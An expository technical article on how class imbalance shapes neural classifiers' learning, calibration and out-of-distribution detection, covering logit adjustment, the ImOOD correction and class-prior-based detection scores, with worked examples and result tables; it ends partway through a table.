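Suppose a network trains on 5,000 pictures of airplanes and 50 of trucks, and starts by giving both classes equal probability for every picture. Its average cross-entropy is 0.69. If it instead gives every picture a 1% probability of being a truck, the average falls to 0.06. The loss on trucks rises from 0.69 to 4.6, but trucks make up only 1% of the pictures. The network can therefore reduce its loss quickly by predicting "airplane" for every picture.

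Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, observed this pattern in small networks trained on 30 two-class datasets, mostly tables of measurements. Training accuracy on the larger class reached 99% within three epochs, or passes through the training data. On most datasets, the loss on the smaller class rose at first, and its training accuracy fell to 0% before recovering. On three balanced datasets, both classes improved at the same pace.

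The networks eventually fitted both classes almost perfectly, but they generally did worse on new examples of the smaller class. Mustapha and colleagues conclude that the networks had overfitted the examples they learned late. But a shortage of examples could cause both the late learning and the poor test accuracy, so the timing alone does not prove their conclusion.

The number of rare examples seems to matter independently of the imbalance ratio. The initial collapse occurred on a dataset of E. coli proteins with just seven examples of the rare class, but not on a mammography dataset with a higher imbalance ratio (42 versus 36) and about as much overlap between classes.

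### The weights of a rare class

The theory of linear classifiers mostly describes where training ends, not the order in which the classes are learned. If a linear classifier can separate the training classes, gradient descent on cross-entropy makes its weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Giving rare examples more weight in the loss does not change this final direction. At least for linear models, then, the explanation does not require the rare class to be learned slowly.

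Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, calculated what the weights look like at the endpoint. In their model, each feature vector is a class mean plus random Gaussian noise, the class means are perpendicular, and there are far more dimensions than examples. Without bias terms, the weight vector of class $c$ approaches

$$w_c = t_c - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} t_j$$

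where $t_c$ is the sum of all training feature vectors of class $c$, and $K$ is the number of classes. In so many dimensions, the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the length of a sum grows with the square root of the number of examples. If each noise vector has length 1, the airplane sum has a length of about 71 and the truck sum about 7. The truck weights are half the truck sum minus half the airplane sum, so they consist mostly of noise from airplanes.

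This noise does not harm the choice between classes in the way one might expect. The subtracted average is the same for every class, so it cancels when the classifier compares two logits. The choice between truck and airplane depends on $(t_{\text{truck}} - t_{\text{airplane}})\cdot x$. For a new truck, the average of this quantity is proportional to $s\,n_{\text{truck}}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $s$ measures how strongly the class mean stands out from the noise. Its standard deviation is proportional to $\sqrt{n_{\text{truck}}+n_{\text{airplane}}}$. The probability that the classifier takes a new truck for an airplane is therefore

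$$Q\left(\frac{s\,n_{\text{truck}}}{\sqrt{n_{\text{truck}}+n_{\text{airplane}}}}\right)$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. With $s = 0.4$ and 50 examples of each class, the error is 2.3%. With the same 50 trucks but 5,000 airplanes, it is 39%, while the error on airplanes is practically zero. In this model, adding airplanes makes trucks harder to recognise.

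Most of that error comes from a misplaced boundary. If both classes have the same $s$, adding a suitable constant to the truck logit makes both errors negligible. For trucks and ships, with 50 and 83 examples, the best constant still leaves an error of about 1%, because both sums include few examples. Bias terms learned through ordinary training do not supply the right constant, and Mor and Carmon show that they make things worse, with the error on the worst class approaching 100% as the number of dimensions grows.

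These formulas hold for linear classifiers on Gaussian data. Mor and Carmon also tested their predictions on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, using features from CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned images. A nonlinear kernel classifier on these features behaved much as predicted. When they fine-tuned all of CLIP, the results agreed only partly with the theory.

Trained image networks show a related imbalance in their final layer. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) found that on ImageNet-LT, classes with more training images had longer weight vectors. They then retrained parts of the network while sampling every class equally often. The table gives accuracy on the balanced test set. Frequent classes have more than 100 training images, and rare classes have fewer than 20.

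| Training | Frequent (%) | Intermediate (%) | Rare (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Whole network retrained | 55.4 | 45.3 | 24.5 | 46.3 |
| Only final layer retrained | 61.5 | 46.2 | 27.0 | 49.5 |

Retraining only the final layer more than tripled accuracy on rare classes, so the features already contained much of the information needed to recognise them. Accuracy on rare classes was still less than half of that on frequent ones, and a better final layer may not be able to close that gap. On iNaturalist 2018, however, just shrinking the longer weight vectors gave an accuracy of about 69% on frequent, intermediate and rare classes alike.

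The explanation also includes larger biases, but the evidence for their role is weaker. Kang, Xie and colleagues dropped the final layer's biases when they rescaled the weights, because the biases had a negligible effect on the logits and predictions.

### New examples land closer to the boundary

A classifier can place every training truck well on the correct side of the boundary and still misclassify many new trucks. In *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) derived how far the scores of new examples fall below those of training examples. Their theory covers a linear classifier on two classes with Gaussian features, where the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of features.

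Let an example's score be its distance from the boundary, positive on the correct side and negative on the wrong side. For new examples, the scores of each class follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The average is $m - b$ for the rare class and $m + b$ for the frequent one. Here $m$ depends on how well the classifier has found the direction that separates the classes, and $b$ is the shift of the boundary towards the rare class. For training examples, the distribution is the same except that every score below the margin $\kappa$ moves up to $\kappa$:

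$$\text{training score} = \max\{\kappa,\ \text{score from the new-example distribution}\}$$

The table shows the effect for the invented values $m = 1.5$, $b = 1$ and $\kappa = 1$.

| | Trucks (rare) | Airplanes (frequent) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of new examples | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Training examples moved up to the margin | 69% | 7% |
| Training examples on the wrong side | 0% | 0% |
| New examples on the wrong side | 31% | 0.6% |

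The classifier makes no training errors on either class, but for trucks this depends much more on having fitted the particular training examples, which does not help with new trucks. The two-class softmax turns a typical new truck's score of 0.5 into a probability of 0.62, and a typical new airplane's score of 2.5 into 0.92. A rule that accepts only pictures with a top probability of at least 0.8 would therefore reject the truck and accept the airplane. The rule would also accept trucks far on the wrong side of the decision boundary and label them "airplane", so low confidence accounts for only some of the errors on rare classes.

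Lyu and colleagues found the same shape in real data when they trained a linear classifier on fixed features of gene activity in blood cells, CIFAR-10 pictures of dogs and deer, and film reviews. The rare class made up 20%, 10% and 2% of the training examples. In each case, training scores piled up at the margin, while test scores followed a bell curve that extended past the boundary. The proof covers only two classes, and the extension to more is a conjecture with some experimental support.

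The theory also concerns calibration, which means that predictions with a stated probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. In simulations, calibration error grew as the rare class became rarer, even after Lyu and colleagues moved the boundary to its best position. They prove a similar trend for the mean squared error of the probabilities, but not for calibration error itself. The miscalibration was overconfidence. This is compatible with low confidence on trucks, because a truck can get a lower probability than an airplane and still get a higher one than the classifier's accuracy justifies.

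### The output far from the training data

The steps so far concern known classes. Cross-entropy only controls the output on training examples, so we need a further step to explain why a classifier accepts outliers with high confidence.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the output can become arbitrarily confident there. Their theorem concerns networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and is linear within each. If one multiplies an input $x$ by an ever larger factor $\alpha$, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of class $c$ is

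$$z_c(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_c \cdot x + a_c$$

where $v_c$ and $a_c$ are constants for that region. The difference between two logits grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the top probability approaches 1. This happens for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical $v_c$ in any region, which is a mild condition for a trained network.

For large $\alpha$, the class with the largest $v_c \cdot x$ wins, and nothing in the proof makes that a frequent class. Larger biases do not make frequent classes win either, because the constants $a_c$ stay fixed while $\alpha v_c \cdot x$ scales with $\alpha$. For example, if truck leads airplane by 2 in $a_c$ and trails by 0.3 in $v_c \cdot x$, truck is ahead by 1.7 at $\alpha = 1$ but behind by 28 at $\alpha = 100$.

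Pixel values also have an upper limit, so a real image cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data. To test inputs within this limit, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a network trained on CIFAR-10 was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1, and then clipped the values to the valid range. The network still gave 99.9% of these images a top probability above 95%. It was less confident on ordinary images from other datasets, with an average top probability of 0.80 on house numbers and 0.76 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images. The training classes were balanced, so overconfidence on outliers does not require class imbalance.

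Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, report contrary evidence. Across eight image and text datasets, they found that predictions tended to approach a constant as inputs became less like the training data. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, this constant is close to the class frequencies in the training set. They traced the effect to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produced smaller features because these matched the directions of the weights less well. The output then depended mostly on the accumulated effect of the biases in all layers, which was close to the class frequencies.

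With balanced classes, this tendency leads to nearly equal probabilities and low confidence. With 5,000 airplanes and 50 trucks, it would give airplane a 99% probability. On CIFAR10-LT, it would give airplane 40%, which favours the largest class but is not high confidence. These figures are extrapolations, because Kang, Setlur and colleagues did not study class imbalance. They mostly tested known classes under new conditions, such as added noise or drawings instead of photographs, and they found exceptions to this tendency, including images deliberately altered to mislead the network.

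The two results involve different ways of being far from the data. Scaling up an input makes its features larger, so differences in the weights determine the outcome, whereas the biases determine it when the features shrink. This may also be why the final layer's biases mattered so little on ImageNet-LT, where the test images belonged to known classes.

Longer weight vectors can favour frequent classes, but not always. Suppose the features of outliers point in random directions relative to the weights. Each logit is then a random number around zero, with a spread proportional to the length of the class's weight vector. With two classes, each has the higher logit half the time, however long its weight vector is. If one of ten classes has a much longer weight vector than the rest, its logit is the highest about half the time instead of a tenth of the time, usually by a wide margin.

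In this simple model, head-class labels are concentrated among high-confidence outliers. That would fit the counts by Liu, Fu and colleagues, in which the outliers that detectors missed mostly got head-class labels and those they caught did not. But real features are not random directions, so the model only shows that weight length could produce such a pattern.

### Few examples or a hard class?

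Rare classes are sometimes also hard to classify. A rare skin lesion has few training images, but it also looks different from a common one, so either could cause a high error rate on it. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, separated the two causes by giving each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes a random number of images, between 9 and 496.

A pretrained network, which they left unchanged, turned the images into features. The detection score was essentially the distance from an input to the nearest class mean. Lee and Kang resampled the images of each class 200 times, recomputed the score of the same input each time, and took the standard deviation of the results. They call this the verdict instability, $T$, and predict that

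$$T(x) \approx \frac{\sigma_c(x)}{\sqrt{n_c}}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of images of the nearest class, and $\sigma_c(x)$ is the spread of that class's features along the line from the class mean to the input. The formula follows from the error in the estimated mean, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_c}$. Only the part of the error along this line changes the distance much.

With the random counts, the formula explained 78% of the variation in instability. When Lee and Kang replaced every count with the average, it explained only 26%. They also computed each class's mean twice, once from more of its images and once from fewer, to keep the class the same.

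| Images per class | Predicted increase in instability | Observed increase (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 reduced to 100 | 2.00 times | 1.96 times |
| 400 reduced to 50 | 2.83 times | 2.73 times |
| 500 reduced to 25 | 4.47 times | 4.20 times |

Having few examples therefore makes a class's distance-based score less reliable, even if the class is no harder than others. By the formula, a class with 50 images has ten times the instability $T$ of an equally varied class with 5,000. Suppose an input scores 0.2 away from the threshold, and $T$ is 0.02 for airplanes and 0.2 for trucks. A different sample of training images would put the input on the other side of the threshold 16% of the time if the nearest class is truck, and almost never if it is airplane.

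Detectors may reject rare classes more often partly because errors in the estimated class mean increase the average Mahalanobis distance to new examples. Instability alone does not explain the pattern, since it can move a score in either direction. In an idealised Gaussian class with 512 features and a known covariance, the squared distance from a new example to the true mean averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. Estimating the mean from $n$ examples raises the average to $512\,(1 + 1/n)$, which is 522 for 50 examples but 614 for five, about three standard deviations above 512. The smallest classes of CIFAR100-LT and ImageNet-LT have five training images, so a single threshold for all classes could reject most of their new examples.

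Lee and Kang also found that a large distance is a poor indicator of an unstable verdict. Far outliers tend to differ from a class in directions where the class itself varies little, so their distances change little when the training images change. Setting aside the inputs with the largest Mahalanobis distances for review would leave less stable verdicts than setting aside inputs at random. The difference was 3% to 4% on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and 13% on a skin lesion dataset with imbalanced classes.

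The network in this experiment had not learned its features from the unequal classes, so the results exclude any damage that imbalance does to the features during training. Stability also does not guarantee that a decision is correct, and the formula was less accurate for classes with fewer than 30 images.

### When imbalance does no harm

High imbalance does not by itself make a classifier fail on the rare class. One of the 30 datasets that Mustapha and colleagues tested contains records of attacks on computer networks and has an imbalance ratio of 110. The classifier still learned both classes at the same pace and recognised new examples of both well. The classes were far apart, with a silhouette coefficient of 0.91. This measure is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones.

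The theory of Lyu and colleagues predicts such exceptions. They analysed what happens when the rare class becomes an ever smaller share of the data as the number of features grows. Their conditions are simpler when written in terms of $r$, the number of features divided by the number of rare examples, and $D$, half the distance between the class means in units of the noise.

| Condition | Error on the rare class, ordinary boundary | Error after the best shift of the boundary |
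|---|---|---|
| $r$ well below $D^2$ | Approaches 0% | Approaches 0% |
| $r$ between $D^2$ and $D^4$ | Approaches 100% | Approaches 0% |
| $r$ well above $D^4$ | No better than chance overall | No better than chance overall |

The number of frequent examples does not appear in these conditions. Once the classes are strongly imbalanced, the result depends on whether there are enough rare examples for the number of features and the distance between the classes. The conditions describe rates of growth in a linear model, so they do not give a cutoff for a particular dataset, but they explain how an imbalance ratio of 36 can harm one pair of classes when a ratio of 110 does not harm another.

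A classifier can separate its known classes well and still accept outliers with high confidence. Hein and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, and it misclassified only 0.5% of test digits. When they showed it handwritten letters, its average top probability was still 0.82.

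## How class frequencies bias the decision to reject an input

A classifier trained on 5,000 airplanes and 50 trucks learns what both look like, but also that trucks are rare. If a picture fits both classes equally well, ordinary training favours "airplane" by a factor of 100. Bayes' rule can be used to remove this preference from the choice of label, and a similar argument gives a correction for the decision to reject an input. The label correction works well. Correcting the rejection decision with class frequencies alone changed the AUROC on CIFAR10-LT by only about 0.3 points, and partly learned corrections produced larger gains.

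### Logit adjustment

For an input $x$ and a class $y$, Bayes' rule is

$$P(y\mid x) = \frac{P(x\mid y)\,P(y)}{P(x)}$$

$P(y)$ is the frequency of the class. $P(x\mid y)$, the class-conditional distribution, describes how likely class $y$ is to produce this particular input. Suppose all $K$ classes become equally common while the pictures within each class stay the same. Then $1/K$ replaces $P(y)$, and the class probabilities become

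$$P^{\text{bal}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; P(x\mid y) \;\propto\; \frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y)}$$

Dividing each probability by the frequency of its class, then rescaling so that they sum to one, therefore gives the probabilities for balanced classes. For logits, the division becomes a subtraction of $\log P(y)$. The idea is old, and Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, developed it into two methods for deep networks. The first leaves the trained network alone and predicts the class with the highest value of

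$$z_y - \tau \log \pi_y$$

where $\pi_y$ is the share of class $y$ in the training set and $\tau$ sets the strength of the correction. Bayes' rule corresponds to $\tau = 1$.

The bicycle from the first section had logits of 4 for airplane and 1 for truck, which made it an airplane with a probability of 95%. With 5,000 airplanes and 50 trucks in the training set, logit adjustment raises truck relative to airplane by log 100, or 4.6. Truck now leads by 1.6, so the label changes to truck, with a probability of 83%. Logit adjustment changes the choice among the known classes, but it does not help to reject the bicycle.

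The second method builds the correction into the training loss:

$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{z_y + \tau\log\pi_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+\tau\log\pi_j}}$$

Here the offsets are used only during training. They put trucks at a disadvantage of 4.6 against airplanes, so the network has to learn larger truck logits to compensate. At test time it predicts from the raw logits. Subtracting the offsets then as well would correct for the imbalance twice, which Menon and colleagues expect to be harmful.

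The table gives their results as balanced error, the average of the error rates of the individual classes.

| Dataset | Ordinary training (%) | Corrected after training, $\tau=1$ (%) | Corrected after training, best $\tau$ (%) | Corrected loss, $\tau=1$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-LT | 27.16 | 22.60 | 19.08 | 22.33 |
| CIFAR100-LT | 61.64 | 58.24 | 57.90 | 56.11 |
| ImageNet-LT | 53.11 | 49.66 | 49.56 | 48.89 |
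| iNaturalist 2018 | 38.66 | 33.98 | 33.80 | 33.64 |

Kang, Xie and colleagues shrank the longer weight vectors, which also favours rare classes but multiplies the logits instead of adding to them. If the truck logit is negative and the airplane logit positive, no rescaling can put truck ahead. The method also relies on frequent classes having longer weight vectors. Menon and colleagues found this pattern on CIFAR10-LT and CIFAR100-LT when they trained with stochastic gradient descent with momentum. When they used Adam, another standard optimiser, weight length was unrelated to class frequency or even greater for rarer classes.

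This weakens one explanation from the previous section, that high-confidence outliers get head-class labels because head classes have longer weight vectors. Liu, Fu and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks with Adam, so head classes may not have had longer weight vectors in the detectors whose errors they counted.

### How large the correction should be

With unlimited data, $\tau = 1$ minimises the balanced error. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) stresses that this requires a classifier calibrated on the training distribution, and deep networks often are not. On CIFAR10-LT, the best $\tau$ gave an error 3.5 points lower than $\tau = 1$.

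*Generalised Balanced Softmax* (Zhu, Raman and colleagues, 2026) tested different strengths of the correction in the training loss on datasets including long-tailed CIFAR, ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist 2018. On most of the datasets, a strength other than 1 gave the highest average recall over classes.

Logit adjustment also assumes that the class-conditional distribution is the same in training and testing, as *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out. New trucks may well come from the same source as the 50 training trucks, but 50 pictures cover little of the variety among trucks. Zhu and colleagues found that in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet-LT, recall on tail classes was about half as high on test images as on training images, while recall on head classes was high on both. Class frequencies contain no information about this gap.

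Two other methods estimate the offsets from the network instead of counting images. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) averages a trained classifier's predictions to find the class frequencies implicit in them, then uses those frequencies to correct the classifier. This raised the accuracy of twelve existing classifiers, six on ImageNet-LT and six on iNaturalist 2018, by 0.2 to 1.7 points. *Neural Prior Estimation* (2026) trains a small extra module to produce the offsets from the features. In a simplified analysis, the learned offset for a class grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of images in the class. In trained networks, the offsets mostly followed the same order as the image counts, but they also varied with how the classes were arranged in feature space. Its accuracy was about the same as that of standard logit adjustment.

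### From labels to rejections

A detector has to estimate $P(i\mid x)$, the probability that an input $x$ belongs to one of the known classes. The softmax probability $P(y\mid x,i)$ is the probability of class $y$ given that the input belongs to a known class. The product of the two is the probability that the input belongs to class $y$.

Liu, Fu and colleagues use this product to extend logit adjustment to detection, in a framework they call ImOOD. Their theorem relates the probability that a detector learns from unequal classes to the one it would give for balanced classes:

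$$P^{\text{bal}}(i\mid x) = \beta(x)\,P(i\mid x), \qquad \beta(x) = \sum_y \gamma_y(x)\,\frac{P(y\mid x,i)}{P(y)}$$

$$\gamma_y(x) = \frac{1}{K}\,\frac{P^{\text{bal}}(x\mid y)}{P(x\mid y)}$$

The factor $\gamma_y(x)$ accounts for any difference between the class-conditional distributions in the balanced and imbalanced data. If these distributions are the same, $\gamma_y(x)$ is $1/K$ for every class and input, and $\beta$ is the average of the values $1/(K\,P(y))$, weighted by the softmax probabilities. On CIFAR10-LT, these values range from 0.25 for airplane to 24.8 for truck. With balanced classes they are all 1, so $\beta$ is 1 and has no effect.

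An input that the classifier classifies as a truck therefore has a large $\beta$, so the detector underestimates the probability that the input belongs to a known class. This happens because the known-class images used to train the detector include few trucks, and even a few training outliers that look like trucks can outnumber them. The training set contains many airplanes, so an outlier that resembles one has a $\beta$ below 1, and the detector overestimates the probability that it belongs to a known class. In the theorem, $\beta$ accounts for both the false rejection of tail-class inputs and the false acceptance of outliers that the classifier assigns to head classes.

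### Probabilities and odds

Take three known classes with frequencies of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and keep the class-conditional distributions fixed, so that $\gamma$ is 1/3. The first input is probably from the rarest class, with softmax probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60. Its factor is

$$\beta = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{0.30}{0.90}+\frac{0.10}{0.09}+\frac{0.60}{0.01}\right) \approx 20.5$$

Suppose the detector gives this input a 0.10 probability of belonging to a known class. Multiplying that by $\beta$ gives 2.05, which is not a valid probability because it exceeds 1.

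The mistake is that Bayes' rule multiplies the odds, not the probability. Let $q$ be the share of inputs that belong to known classes, and let $o$ stand for "outlier". The odds that $x$ belongs to a known class are

$$\frac{P(i\mid x)}{P(o\mid x)} = \frac{q\,P(x\mid i)}{(1-q)\,P(x\mid o)}, \qquad P(x\mid i)=\sum_y P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

If the known classes become equally common and nothing else changes, only $P(x\mid i)$ changes, to $\frac{1}{K}\sum_y P(x\mid y)$. Applying Bayes' rule within the known classes gives $P(x\mid y) = P(y\mid x,i)\,P(x\mid i)/P(y)$. Substituting this into the sum yields

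$$P^{\text{bal}}(x\mid i) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_y \frac{P(y\mid x,i)}{P(y)}\;P(x\mid i) = \beta(x)\,P(x\mid i)$$

The odds are therefore multiplied by $\beta$. Writing $p$ for the original probability $P(i\mid x)$, the corrected probability is

$$P^{\text{bal}}(i\mid x) = \frac{\beta p}{1-p+\beta p}$$

For the first input, this is 2.05/(0.90 + 2.05), or about 0.69. The second input in the table is an outlier that resembles the most frequent class.

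| Input | Softmax probabilities | $\beta$ | Original probability | Probability times $\beta$ | Corrected through the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable tail-class image | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | 20.5 | 0.10 | 2.05 | 0.69 |
| Outlier resembling the head class | 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Before the correction, the outlier scores higher than the tail-class image. Afterwards it correctly scores lower, although it would still be accepted at a threshold of 0.5.

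In their proof, Liu, Fu and colleagues multiply the probability because they assume that $P(x)$, the overall frequency of the input, is the same for balanced and unequal classes. This assumption cannot hold in general if the class-conditional distributions are fixed, because when rare classes become more common, so do pictures that look like them. The first input becomes 2.95 times as common, so 2.05 has to be divided by 2.95, which gives 0.69.

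Multiplying the odds by $\beta$ adds $\log\beta$ to the detector's logit, so it is the counterpart of logit adjustment. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that with two classes, logit adjustment is equivalent to moving the decision threshold. In detection, the two classes are "known" and "outlier", but $\beta$ depends on the input, so each input effectively gets its own threshold.

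On CIFAR10-LT, with fixed class-conditional distributions, the correction can raise the odds by a factor of up to 25 but lower them by at most a factor of 4. It depends only on the softmax probabilities, so an outlier with the same probabilities as a real truck gets the same boost.

### Training with the correction

Liu, Fu and colleagues mainly apply the theorem during training. Their detector is an extra output $g(x)$ of the classifier, which the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns into the probability of belonging to a known class. It trains on known-class images and auxiliary outliers with binary cross-entropy, the two-class version of the usual loss. In place of $g$, the loss uses the corrected value $g - \Delta$, where

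$$\Delta(x) = \log\big[(\beta(x)-1)\,e^{g(x)}+\beta(x)\big]$$

This follows from setting the balanced probability equal to $\beta$ times the unbalanced one and solving for the unbalanced logit. The network's output then serves as the balanced detector.

For example, suppose $g = 0$ for both inputs above, so the network gives each an even chance of being an outlier. For the tail-class image, $\Delta$ is 3.7, which raises the loss from 0.69 to 3.71 and pushes $g$ up strongly. For the outlier, $\Delta$ is −0.4, which raises the loss from 0.69 to 0.92 and pushes $g$ down a little harder than before. To keep the correction from working against the ordinary loss, Liu, Fu and colleagues set negative values of $\Delta$ to zero for known-class images and positive values to zero for outliers. After training they use $\sigma(g)$ directly, so the method adds no computation at test time.

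Multiplying the probability instead of the odds causes a problem here too. If $\beta$ is below 1 and $\sigma(g)$ is at least as large as $\beta$, the expression inside the logarithm is zero or negative, so $\Delta$ is undefined. This happens, for example, when the network accepts an outlier with a $\beta$ of 0.83 with a probability of 0.9, which is one of the errors the method is meant to correct. With the odds, $\Delta$ would be $\log\beta$, which is always defined.

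The other impossible case, a probability above 1, is handled by the factor $\gamma$. An additional layer of the network outputs $\gamma_y(x)$ for each class and input, and training adds the penalty

$$\mathcal{L}_\gamma = \max\{0,\; \beta(x)\,\sigma(g(x)) - 1\}$$

With $\gamma$ fixed at 1/3, the tail-class image would have a penalty of 1.05, which a smaller $\gamma$ removes. The theorem agrees exactly with Bayes' rule for the odds when $\gamma = (1/K)/(1-p+\beta p)$, with $\beta$ computed for constant $\gamma$. This value is 0.11 for the tail-class image and 0.37 for the outlier. The penalty does not determine this value, since it is zero for any corrected probability up to 1, but it pushes $\gamma$ in the right direction.

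On CIFAR10-LT, the learned $\gamma$ was higher for images of head classes than for those of tail classes. Liu, Fu and colleagues argue that a few training images cover only a small part of a tail class, so the network overestimates how likely the class is to produce images like them, which lowers $\gamma$. But the penalty could produce the same pattern on its own. The detection loss does not train the layer that outputs $\gamma$, so only the penalty does, and the penalty is largest where $\beta$ is large. The pattern is therefore weak evidence for their explanation.

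### How much the frequencies explain

Liu, Fu and colleagues compared several versions of $\gamma$ on CIFAR10-LT. They also tried correcting an already trained detector at test time by multiplying its probabilities by $\beta$.

| Correction | Applied | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 90.06 | 33.39 |
| Constant $\gamma$ | In training | 89.75 | 32.67 |
| $\gamma$ learned for each class | In training | 92.04 | 31.24 |
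| $\gamma$ learned for each class and input | In training | 92.23 | 29.95 |
| Constant $\gamma$ | At test time | 90.34 | 32.10 |
| $\gamma$ from a fitted curve | At test time | 90.86 | 30.80 |

When $\gamma$ is constant, the correction depends only on the class frequencies and the softmax probabilities. Using a constant $\gamma$ lowered the AUROC by 0.31 points in training and raised it by 0.28 points at test time. Both changes are about as large as the standard deviation between runs that the paper reports for similar detectors. FPR95 improved by about one point in both cases.

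The fitted curve expresses the values of $\gamma$ that another network had learned as a smooth function of the predicted class. It raised the AUROC by 0.80 points without retraining, compared with 2.17 points for the full method. Part of the benefit therefore comes from correcting existing scores better, but most of it seems to require training.

These results suggest that class frequencies alone explain little of the harm to detection. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, detectors trained with auxiliary outliers reached an AUROC of 96% to 97% on the balanced CIFAR-10. If this detector would do as well on balanced data, imbalance and the smaller training set lower its AUROC by more than 6 points. The full method recovers about a third of that loss, and the constant correction at test time recovers less than a twentieth.

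Even the gain from a learned $\gamma$ may not be due to the frequencies. $\gamma_y$ and $P(y)$ appear in the formula only as the ratio $\gamma_y / P(y)$, so a freely learned $\gamma_y$ could cancel the frequency or replace it. The paper does not report training with a learned $\gamma$ but without the frequencies, which would have shown whether the frequencies matter.

The constant correction may also have done badly because of how the method computes $\beta$. Liu, Fu and colleagues train their classifier with the logit-adjusted loss, so the softmax of its raw logits already gives probabilities for balanced classes. Their formula for $\beta$ divides this softmax by the class frequencies again. If their code follows this formula, it makes the double correction that Menon and colleagues warned about.

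The double correction would matter most for inputs whose class is uncertain to the classifier. Suppose a logit-adjusted classifier trained on CIFAR10-LT gives an outlier equal probabilities for all ten classes. After conversion back to the training frequencies, the probabilities equal those frequencies, and $\beta$ is 1. Without the conversion, $\beta$ is 6.2, which makes the outlier look much more like a known class. A learned $\gamma$ could partly undo this.

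Another possible reason is that the right correction differs between inputs of the same class. For labels, *Beyond Logit Adjustment* (2026) proves that no fixed offset per class can restore the best ordering if different inputs require conflicting corrections for the same pair of classes. For detection, however, letting $\gamma$ vary with the input improved AUROC by only 0.19 points over using a separate $\gamma$ for each class.

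As a training method, ImOOD improves most detectors it has been combined with. The table compares AUROCs with and without it.

| Training set | Detector | Without ImOOD (%) | With ImOOD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-LT | Outlier exposure | 89.91 | 91.52 |
| CIFAR10-LT | Energy | 90.27 | 91.41 |
| CIFAR10-LT | Mahalanobis distance | 88.26 | 89.30 |
| CIFAR10-LT | PASCL | 90.99 | 92.93 |
| CIFAR10-LT | COCL | 93.28 | 93.55 |
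| CIFAR100-LT | PASCL | 73.32 | 74.23 |
| CIFAR100-LT | COCL | 78.25 | 78.50 |
| ImageNet-LT | PASCL | 68.00 | 74.69 |
| ImageNet-LT | COCL | 73.87 | 75.84 |

ImOOD's gain over PASCL on CIFAR10-LT shrinks from 1.9 points to 0.4 when the imbalance ratio falls from 100 to 50, as expected from a correction for imbalance. Liu, Fu and colleagues also recounted the errors by class and found that ImOOD rejected fewer tail-class images and accepted fewer outliers as head classes, but both tendencies remained.

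### Correcting a trained classifier

An operator who can't retrain a classifier can still change its detection score. In *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) observe that common scores treat equal class probabilities as the clearest sign of an outlier. The maximum softmax probability, for instance, is lowest in that case. They argue that when the classes are unequal in frequency, an input is most likely to be an outlier if its predicted probabilities match the class frequencies.

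Their argument assumes that outliers are statistically independent of the known-class labels. If so, an outlier carries no information about which known class to choose, and the best prediction is the class frequencies. A trained network may not output those frequencies, however, since a bicycle may well look more like a truck than like an airplane. Kang, Setlur and colleagues did find that outputs on unfamiliar inputs tended towards the class frequencies, with exceptions.

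Jiang and colleagues propose two corrections. The first replaces equal probabilities with the class frequencies wherever a score uses them. For the maximum softmax probability, this gives

$$S(x) = \max_c\,(p_c - \pi_c)$$

In the three-class example, the outlier originally scores 0.95 and the tail-class image 0.60. The corrected scores are 0.05 and 0.59, so the tail-class image now looks more familiar than the outlier. But the correction also limits images of the most frequent class to a score of at most 0.10, even when the classifier is certain.

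The second correction applies to scores that do not explicitly use equal probabilities. It multiplies each score by one minus the cosine similarity between the softmax probabilities and the class frequencies. This weight is 0.002 for the outlier and 0.54 for the tail-class image.

Jiang and colleagues' method differs from ImOOD when the softmax probabilities equal the class frequencies. Their method treats this output as the strongest evidence of an outlier, whereas in ImOOD $\beta$ is 1 and the detector's decision stays the same.

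They trained a ResNet101 on a heavily imbalanced sample of ImageNet and tested it on four sets of outliers: iNaturalist, the scene collections SUN and Places, and textures. They corrected the maximum softmax probability, energy, GradNorm and ODIN scores. GradNorm measures how strongly the network's weights would have to change to bring the output closer to equal probabilities. ODIN is the maximum softmax probability at a high temperature.

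| Score | Correction | Original average AUROC (%) | Corrected average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Replacement | 60.03 | 60.71 |
| GradNorm | Replacement | 71.26 | 76.05 |
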